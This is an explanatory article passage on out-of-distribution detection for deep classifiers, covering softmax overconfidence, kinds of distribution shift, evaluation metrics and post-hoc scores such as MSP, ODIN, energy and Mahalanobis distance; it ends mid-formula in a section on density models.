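# Out-of-distribution detection and epistemic uncertainty estimation for deep networks

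## What it means for an input to be unfamiliar to a classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Epistemic uncertainty estimation is the related task of measuring how much of the doubt about a model's answer comes from gaps in what the model learned. Research on both centres on deep neural networks, programs that compute an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings (weights) learned from examples. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates the practical need with a network that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, the network may receive pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and without some safeguard it will classify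 those as one of its lesion types too. The same concern arises in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that help aircraft land, lists the European regulator EASA among the authorities that stress the need for runtime monitoring.

### From an image to a class

Take a network that sorts photographs into two classes, cat and dog. Its layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which training has shaped to be useful for telling cats from dogs. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, once for each class. These totals are the logits, the raw class scores. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities. If D is the logit for dog and C the logit for cat,

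p(dog) = exp(D) / (exp(D) + exp(C)),

and a network with more classes has one term in the denominator for each. The answer is the class with the highest probability.

Because the exponential in the softmax function grows quickly, a small difference in logits becomes a large difference in probability. Logits of 2 for dog and 0 for cat give dog a probability of 88%, and logits of 5 and 0 give more than 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence of classifiers to this effect. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

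The formula also makes the network always choose one of its classes, because the probabilities for cat and dog must sum to one, which leaves nothing for "neither". The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of −8 and −10 give the same 88% as 2 and 0. The low pair may mean that the image matched neither class well, but the probabilities don't show this.

None of this is a defect under the conditions for which people usually design classifiers. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls these conditions the closed-world assumption, under which every test input comes from the same distribution as the training data. If every input is a cat or a dog, "neither" is never the right answer. But training puts no limit on the logits for inputs from outside that distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection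 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an aeroplane may get a high dog score if it happens to contain the features that separate dogs from cats.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. "Distribution" here means the whole process that determines which images appear, with which labels, and how often. Suppose the cat-dog network was trained on sharp daylight photographs and is then given a blurred photograph of a dog, a picture of a fox and a picture of an aeroplane.

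The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, in which inputs look different but their correct labels are still among the trained classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label, given the input, does not. The fox and the aeroplane are cases of semantic shift, because their correct labels are not among the trained classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so a pencil sketch of a fox would show both. In its example of a self-driving system, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system never learned that category. Night-time is a covariate shift because the categories stay the same, though the system may well perform worse.

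Among inputs from new classes, the fox is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training classes, and the aeroplane is far-OOD. There is no agreed boundary between the two. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that supports 40 detection methods, separates them by content where possible. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, it counts pictures of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, is too varied for this, so the benchmark groups its test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, consider the word misleading because a blurred dog is nearer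 to the training data than any fox, and OOD benchmarks had mostly left such pictures out.

Most researchers use "OOD" only for new classes, so they would not want a detector to flag the blurred dog. A good classifier should cope with blur, and a detector that rejects blurred dogs does harm. But Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, a hospital may want answers only for scans that match the training data exactly, and it may be inappropriate for a game-playing program to act in any environment other than its own. Their broader definition covers both policies by counting an input as OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it.

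Zhang and colleagues report that they found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, and propose one. It involves two distributions over pairs of an input and its label, a reference distribution and a new one. The new distribution is OOD if, for every number δ between 0 and 1, some region of pairs has probability greater than δ under the new distribution and probability zero under the reference. Informally, one can draw a boundary around as much of the new data as one likes without enclosing any of the reference data. Pictures of cars are OOD by this definition relative to a collection of labelled animal pictures.

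The definition has some odd consequences. It applies to distributions, not single images, so a stream that is half foxes and half ordinary dogs is not OOD, because no region without training data contains more than half of it. The definition also seems to classify the blurred dogs as OOD if the training distribution contains no blur, since a blurred image labeled "dog" then has probability zero. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count such images as in-distribution because the label is on the list. In practice, the benchmarks use this label rule rather than the formula.

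Even the rule about labels leaves some cases unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and recorded a network's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No step clearly marks where familiar images stop, and they ask whether a picture of a dog at the last step is still a picture of a dog. A very rare input, such as a hairless dog, may also still belong to the training distribution, which is why Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the older statistical problem of finding outliers.

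### Four tasks that people confuse

Papers in this area tend to state the same goal, catching a classifier's mistakes before they do damage, but then do one of four different things.

- Error prediction: estimating, for a single input, whether the classifier's answer is wrong.
- OOD detection: estimating whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, whatever the classifier answered.
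- Calibration: making stated confidence agree with the frequency of being right, so that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct.
- Robustness: keeping accuracy up when the data shift.

The table gives the correct behaviour for a few images. OOD detection has two columns because detecting new classes and detecting any distribution shift are different tasks.

| Picture | Network's answer | Error predictor | Detector of new classes | Detector of any shift |
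|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | dog | accept | accept | accept |
| Sharp dog with catlike ears | cat | flag | accept | accept |
| Blurred dog | dog | accept | accept | flag |
| Blurred dog | cat | flag | accept | flag |
| Fox | dog | flag | flag | flag |

The sharp image of a dog with catlike ears is the dangerous case. Even a flawless OOD detector accepts the network's wrong answer, because the image is in-distribution. A detector that flags any shift makes the opposite error on the blurred dog, rejecting the network's correct answer. Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants safety should judge a monitor by the errors it stops, and that a good OOD score can give a false impression of safety. Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that researchers say they want to detect failures, but test whether their methods can detect images from another dataset.

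Detecting new classes has some advantages over predicting errors. Which answers are wrong depends on the network, so error prediction gives each network a different test, whereas a fox is a new class for every network trained without foxes. The system's owner can also respond to a "new class" alarm by collecting fox pictures and adding a category, but an alarm that means only "probably wrong" doesn't show that this is needed. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that in some problems, such as spotting anomalies in unlabelled data, there is no classifier whose errors one could predict.

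Calibration is different from error prediction. A network that assigns 90% confidence to every photograph and classifies 90% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the ones it gets wrong. Conversely, a network's scores may rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be far off as probabilities. A cat-dog network cannot be calibrated on foxes, because its accuracy on them is zero and, with two classes, its top probability is always at least 50%.

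Robustness prevents mistakes, whereas the other three only help people notice or weigh them. Better training may teach a network to recognise blurred dogs, so that they no longer need to be flagged, but it cannot produce a correct answer for the fox, because the network has no fox class.

### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself. For example, a photograph taken in near-darkness may show an outline that fits a cat and a small dog equally well, and more training pictures would not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training examples would remove it. Uncertainty about the fox is epistemic, as is uncertainty about a dog of a breed missing from the training set.

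*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, makes nearly the same distinction between "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection". However, its ambiguity category also includes cases where the model's form is too simple, such as a model that can only draw a straight boundary where the true boundary curves. More data will not help there either, but the limitation is in the model rather than the world. A softmax output of 50% cat and 50% dog could result from any of these causes.

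### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags those that score below a threshold. The most common measure of a detector's quality, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as less familiar than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three ID images of dogs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two OOD images, a fox and an aeroplane, score 0.80 and 0.60. The dog scores higher than the OOD image in five of the six possible pairs, all except the 0.70 dog and the fox, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

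FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95%) fixes a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. However, papers disagree about which group is "positive". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, and some papers that do not state theirs. If OOD inputs are the positives, as in *OpenOOD v1.5*, FPR@95 is a different quantity, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

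OOD detection is easier in benchmarks than in deployment because benchmarks often set a new threshold for each collection of OOD images, while a deployed system has to use one threshold for all of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, and fixed the threshold so that it flagged 5% of familiar images. The detector then missed 4% of the images in one OOD collection, 11% in another and 51% in a third, which consisted of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90, which most readers would consider good. Results also depend on which images count as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of the trained ImageNet classes to the familiar set, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10%. Current detectors seem prone to flagging altered images of familiar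 classes, such as a blurred picture of a dog.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of OOD inputs. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.6% of its 5,075 alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, 94% of its alarms would be real. For at least half of the alarms to be real in the 1-in-1,000 setting, the detector could flag no more than about 0.08% of familiar inputs.

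Medical researchers often face this problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on finding early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, warns that a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms, and that AUROC alone does not reveal this burden. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also starts from the fact that clinics see mostly familiar inputs, but suggests that developers might favour highly sensitive detectors to avoid missing the rare exceptions. These priorities conflict, and which should prevail depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary check.

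### Where the problem came from

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer predates deep learning. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's work of 1957, and the optimal rule is still called Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a refusal incurs a smaller loss d. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − d. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as the refusal rate rises. However, the rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and it was designed for ambiguous inputs rather than unfamiliar ones. In 1994 Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel input as an important source of error in neural networks, gave a procedure for measuring novelty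 and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. The same year, *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ* (1994) argued that a program for diagnosing reactor events should answer "don't know" to an event unlike any in its training set. The modern field dates from 2016, when neural networks were moving into real products. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that classifiers often "fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence, so that a diagnostic system might never pass a hard case to a doctor. They defined error prediction and OOD detection as two related problems, set standard tests for both, and proposed the network's highest softmax probability as a baseline.

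## Scores read from a trained classifier

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use numbers that a trained classifier already computes. Post-hoc detectors do this by turning the network's logits or features into an OOD score. They require no retraining, so people can use them even on a network that someone else trained.

The scores are based on two ideas, that low confidence is a sign of an unfamiliar input and that unusual features are too. A classifier learns to give photographs of dogs a high dog probability, but its training data includes no foxes, so a fox may match the dog features only partly and get a less confident prediction. Most dog photographs also have similar features, and those of an aeroplane may lie far from them even when the logits favour dog.

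### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the simplest version of the first idea, using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as their baseline score. They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech and recorded the MSP of every test input. For error prediction, they compared the MSPs of correctly and incorrectly classified inputs from familiar data. For OOD detection, they compared the MSPs of familiar test inputs with those of inputs from another dataset.

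MSP predicted errors well, though its AUROC on images fell as the classifiers' error rates rose. The AUROC was 0.97 for MNIST handwritten digits (1.7% error rate), 0.93 for CIFAR-10 (5%), and 0.87 for CIFAR-100 (21%), which is a similar set of small photographs with a hundred classes. On text, it was 0.82 for a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and 0.96 for one that labelled the part of speech of each word in newswire articles.

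The table gives a selection of the results for OOD detection.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST typeface characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
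| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 1.00 | 52% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 64% |

The last column shows why an MSP is not a literal level of confidence. The digit classifier gave random noise an MSP of 91%, which is meaningless as a probability, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for the noise was still 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own but often good enough for ranking inputs.

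The same MSP can also mean different things in different networks. Noise averaged 77% with both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, noise scored higher on average than the real photographs the network misclassified, which averaged 66%. Each network therefore needs its own threshold, set using data familiar to it, and a rule such as "distrust anything below 80%" will not carry over to other networks.

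The worst result, 0.61 for weblogs, is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the weblogs as unusually close to the training text. The weblogs are also a covariate shift, since they contain the same nouns and verbs as newswire. If the program labels them accurately, it should accept them, but the AUROC does not measure that accuracy. The product reviews and the noisy speech are covariate shifts too, whereas the typeface characters and the five extra newsgroup topics are semantic shifts. The experiments therefore use one name for two of the tasks from the previous section, detecting new classes and detecting any shift.

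MSP seems to respond to how much an input disrupts the classifier's predictions, so it can miss a plainly unusual input that disrupts them little. Two speech experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest this. In the first, background noise more than doubled the recogniser's errors, and MSP separated noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all eight kinds of noise. For this experiment, they left the recogniser's "blank" symbol out of the softmax because it gets a high probability at most moments whatever the sound. In the second, they used a different recogniser, whose error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4% on distorted speech. Here MSP had an average AUROC of 0.80, and only 0.68 for restaurant noise.

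The second recogniser's features did contain evidence of the noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder, a set of layers that reconstructs the input from the features, and trained a small extra network to tell clean inputs from artificially distorted ones. This "abnormality module" raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.97, even though it was trained on different distortions from those in the test. The improvement showed that MSP leaves useful information unused, although the new score no longer came from an unchanged classifier.

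### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that MSP also fails far from the training data in a very common type of network, because confidence rises as inputs move further away. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a number if it is positive and output zero otherwise.

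The theorem is about multiplying an input x, written as a list of numbers, by a factor α. For almost every x, the probability that the network gives to some class approaches 1 as α grows. The only condition is that no two classes have logits that respond identically to the input in any of the regions described below. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because ordinary training would hardly ever produce a network that violates it.

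The proof has three steps.

1. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus constants. There are finitely many patterns. They divide the space of all inputs into finitely many regions, each of them convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
2. Multiplying x by a growing α traces a straight line outwards from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to a region after leaving it. Because their number is finite, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there.
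3. In that last region each logit has the form α·s + a, where the slope s and the constant a depend on the class. The class with the steepest slope eventually overtakes all others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

The word "almost" in the theorem covers the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

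Suppose the dog logit is 2α + 1 and the cat logit is α + 3. At α = 1 the logits are 3 and 4, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 73%. At α = 5 they are 11 and 8, and "dog" has a probability of 95%. At α = 12 they are 25 and 15, and "dog" has a probability of more than 99.99%.

Hein and colleagues also point out that dividing the logits by a constant cannot prevent this, because the lead still grows without limit. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which do not have this problem. The logits of a radial basis function network are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps fade to zero, so the logits become equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

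The theorem has a limitation for photographs, since pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the smallest scaling factor that raised a network's confidence on random noise images to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the values were clipped to that range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. The mechanism thus produces overconfident predictions on valid images too, although these images are deliberately constructed and give little evidence of how often pictures of foxes or aeroplanes get them. Training a network to give low confidence on noise raised the median factor on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, but the network still reached 99.9% confidence after enough scaling.

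### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, the first prominent improvement on MSP. ODIN keeps the softmax but changes its input.

1. The network classifies the image as usual. This remains its answer, so ODIN does not affect accuracy.
2. ODIN divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of class i becomes exp(f_i/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T). In most of the experiments the best T was 1,000.
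3. It computes the gradient of the log probability of the top class, which is a list of numbers showing how quickly this quantity changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the probability: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_top(x; T)).
4. The altered image goes through the network, again with temperature T. ODIN accepts the image as familiar if the highest probability exceeds a threshold, which Liang and colleagues set so that 95% of ID images pass.

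The temperature helps because the ordinary MSP depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a network has the classes dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog might get logits of 10, 8 and 0, because a dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. An unfamiliar object might get 5, 2 and 2. The MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.91 for the unfamiliar object, which is the wrong order. With T = 1,000, the top probabilities are 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the dog scores higher. The difference is small, but only the order matters for detection.

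Liang and colleagues explain this with an approximation. Let U₁ be the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ the average of the squared gaps. For large T, the softmax score ranks images roughly by U₁ − U₂/(2T). ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises their scores. But among images with the same U₁, ID images tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores, because a dog's other logits are spread out while those of an unfamiliar object lie closer together. A high temperature makes the second term negligible, so images are ranked by the average gap, which is 6 for the dog in the example and 3 for the unfamiliar object. Raising T much above 100 brought little further benefit. Calibration also divides the logits by a temperature, but for a different purpose and, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes,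 with a much milder temperature.

The pixel changes help for another reason. To a first approximation, they raise the log probability of the top class by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, even among images that start with the same score. A small change therefore raises the score of a typical dog more than that of a typical unfamiliar object. The technique reverses a well-known attack on classifiers, which uses small pixel changes to lower the probability of the correct class. If ε is too large, the approximation no longer holds and detection gets worse.

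The reported gains were large. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped images from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) as OOD inputs, FPR@95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. A Wide ResNet improved less on the same task, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Most of these OOD images were either noise or came from datasets quite different from the training photographs. ODIN helped much less when the OOD classes resembled the training classes. When Liang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR@95 fell only from 57.1% to 47.2%, and with the datasets swapped it barely changed, from 81.8% to 81.4%. They also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs. In one example, a red pepper from an untrained class got logits much like those of an apple from a trained class, and a score computed only from the logits cannot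 separate two images whose logits are the same.

### The objection to ODIN's tuning

ODIN has two settings, the temperature T and ε, which Liang and colleagues chose using OOD images. For each OOD collection, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR@95. They then tested on the rest of the same collection. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this gave the original method a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, and proposes choosing ε without OOD images. In deployment, nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and anyone who had a thousand examples of them could train the network to recognise them instead.

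Liang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested settings tuned on one collection on the others. For the DenseNet with resized TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD set, tuning on any one of six collections, two of them pure noise, gave an FPR@95 of 7.5%. Tuning on the seventh gave 14.9%, still far better than the 40.7% of MSP. They concluded that the choice of tuning images hardly matters.

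A later experiment made this conclusion look too optimistic. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned ODIN without any OOD images, using ID photographs altered to fool the classifier. On a CIFAR-10 network, FPR@95 rose only from 28% to 30% for TinyImageNet, but from 13% to 60% for pictures of house numbers, which Liang and colleagues had not included in their CIFAR tests. On a CIFAR-100 network, it rose from 37% to 88% for house numbers, worse than the 80% of plain MSP. Settings that suit one kind of OOD image can evidently fail on another, so the original results are best read as ODIN's performance when the user already has samples of the kind of image it must detect.

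### The energy score

A score without settings avoids the problem of tuning. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed one that uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes. Familiar inputs should have low energy. It is easier to work with the negative energy, −E(x), which is high for familiar inputs. This quantity is known as the log-sum-exp of the logits and is always close to the largest logit or somewhat above it.

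The table compares three sets of logits for a network with the classes dog, cat and truck. The third column gives the average gap between the top logit and the others. ODIN without its pixel changes ranks inputs by this gap at high temperatures.

| Logits | MSP | Average gap | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 4.5 | 5.02 |
| 15, 11, 10 | 0.976 | 4.5 | 15.02 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 0.500 | 7.5 | 15.69 |

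The first two rows have the same MSP because their logits differ only by a constant. Their MSPs stay equal at any temperature, so their average gaps are equal too. The energy score separates them by ten points. If high logits indicate that an image contains many features of the trained classes, the first image is more likely to be OOD. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 network. An ID photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number had 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

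The third row could come from a picture that looks equally like a dog and a cat. MSP ranks it as the least familiar of the three, while the other two scores rank it as the most familiar. Their ranking is the right one for detecting new classes, since the picture shows a trained class and the doubt is aleatoric. MSP's ranking is right for predicting errors, because the network will misclassify such pictures about half the time. A change that improves performance on one of these tasks can therefore reduce it on the other.

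The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. ID inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues think this is why MSP separates ID and OOD inputs less well than energy does.

Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs of that kind are in the training distribution. In an energy-based model, the log density is the negative energy minus a constant, so ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them by negative energy. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary classifier training also lowers the energy of the training data. This is at most a tendency, because adding 10 to all the logits for one image lowers its energy by 10 without changing its class probabilities or the training loss. Two networks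 with the same predictions and losses can therefore rank the same images differently by energy, so the connection with density has to be checked by experiment.

In their experiments with a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD collections, the average FPR@95 fell from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0% with energy. ODIN, even with tuning, averaged 35.7%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, however, and on texture images it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Energy was much better than MSP near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but about the same or worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%.

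The problem shown by the ReLU theorem also affects energy. In the earlier example, where the dog logit was 2α + 1, the negative energy grows with that logit, so an input looks more familiar the further it lies from the training data. This happens whenever the logit of the winning class rises along the line.

### Distance between features

The scores so far use the logits, which keep only what a network needs in order to choose between its classes. Lee and colleagues instead used the features, and measured how far those of a new input lie from the features of each trained class. They take f(x) to be the list of features in the last layer before the logits. From the training data they compute the average feature list μ_c of every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ, a table recording how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score is

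M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Higher scores again mean more familiar inputs.

With the matrix, the distance measures deviations relative to normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An input that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is quite ordinary. An input that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16 and is far more unusual, although both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the average. In a test with TinyImageNet pictures as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance worked better than both Euclidean distance and MSP.

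The Mahalanobis distance can flag an aeroplane that a cat-dog network classifies as a dog with high confidence. Softmax confidence is high for any input well to the dog side of the boundary between the classes, however far it is from actual dogs. The Mahalanobis distance is large if the features are far from both class averages, including in directions that don't affect the choice between cat and dog. It also works better on the inputs in the ReLU theorem, because their features normally grow without limit as α increases, and so does their distance from every class average.

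Lee and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Under these assumptions, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that the features of a trained softmax network might be Gaussian. This does not follow, because features with other distributions can also feed a good softmax classifier. To support the suggestion, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average and found about the same accuracy as with softmax. This result shows that the averages are well placed, but it provides little evidence about the outer edges of the clusters, where a detector has to set its threshold.

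The basic distance was only part of the method they tested. They also changed the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, but to reduce the distance to the nearest class, and they combined distances from several layers of the network in a weighted sum. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD inputs, the basic distance had an FPR@95 of 45%, which was better than MSP (68%) but worse than ODIN (13%). Adding the pixel changes lowered it to 8%, and the full method reached 4%.

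These additions also needed tuning. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues chose the size of the pixel changes and the weights of the layers using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD collection in question. The weights came from a small classifier trained to tell these two groups apart. When they tuned with altered ID photographs instead, FPR@95 on the house numbers rose from 4% to 24% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 8% to 58% for a CIFAR-100 network. The method still beat ODIN under the same restriction, but the objection to ODIN's tuning applies to it too. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis method had an average FPR@95 of 37.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than energy, and 54.0% on CIFAR-100, much better than energy. By 2020, all the newer scores had beaten MSP on small images, but their order depended on the training data and on what the researchers chose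 to tune.

### A correction to the distance

Later users mostly applied the Mahalanobis distance to the last layer of features alone, and its results varied greatly between networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation to the Gaussian assumption. They compared two ImageNet networks, a SwinV2 and a vision transformer, on NINCO, a collection whose makers had removed pictures of ImageNet classes. The SwinV2 was more accurate (87.1% against 84.5%) but had a higher FPR@95 (58.2% against 31.3%).

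The difference lay in the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared features). With a thousand or so Gaussian features, random variations largely average out, so all the vectors of a class should have nearly the same length. When Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the fitted Gaussians, the lengths did cluster tightly. The SwinV2 network's real feature vectors varied far more in length, both within classes and between them. The score therefore partly measured length. It rated images with short vectors as familiar whatever they showed, and images with long vectors as suspicious even when they were ordinary ImageNet photographs. This also explained why the detector often wrongly accepted plain black pictures, which produce little activity in a network and hence short vectors.

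Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the original vector and ‖φ(x)‖ its length. They then compute the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distance as before. The method needs no OOD data and has no settings. On NINCO it cut the SwinV2 network's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same figure as the vision transformer's.

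Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections. The average FPR@95 was 42.5% for the original distance, 34.9% for the normalised one, 52.7% for MSP and 53.0% for energy. Energy therefore did not have the advantage over MSP that it had shown on small images in 2020. Normalisation worsened detection for three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose vectors already had the regular lengths that the Gaussian assumption requires, which supports the explanation.

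They also tried 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. With three different networks, the original distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds, and the normalised distance failed on none. A drawback of normalisation, in theory, is that the distance no longer grows without limit for the scaled inputs of the ReLU theorem, because vectors of length one can never be very far apart. But real pictures have limited pixel values anyway, and for them the short vectors were evidently the bigger problem.

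## Density models and training on example outliers

The scores in the previous section depend on features that a network learned for separating its classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs is not rewarded for learning what aeroplanes look like, or even what all cats and dogs have in common. To supply this missing information, researchers have either trained a separate network, called a density model, on the inputs alone, or shown the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training.

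### The argument for density models

A density model assigns each input x a number p(x), which is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. In 1994, Bishop proposed using such a model to filter a classifier's inputs. Where the density is low, the classifier had few examples to learn from, so its answers are unreliable and the system should decline to answer. The density model can be trained without class labels or examples of outliers.

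By the late 2010s, several kinds of neural network could compute densities for photographs. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A flow model such as Glow uses reversible steps to turn the image into a list of numbers z, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Its log density is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

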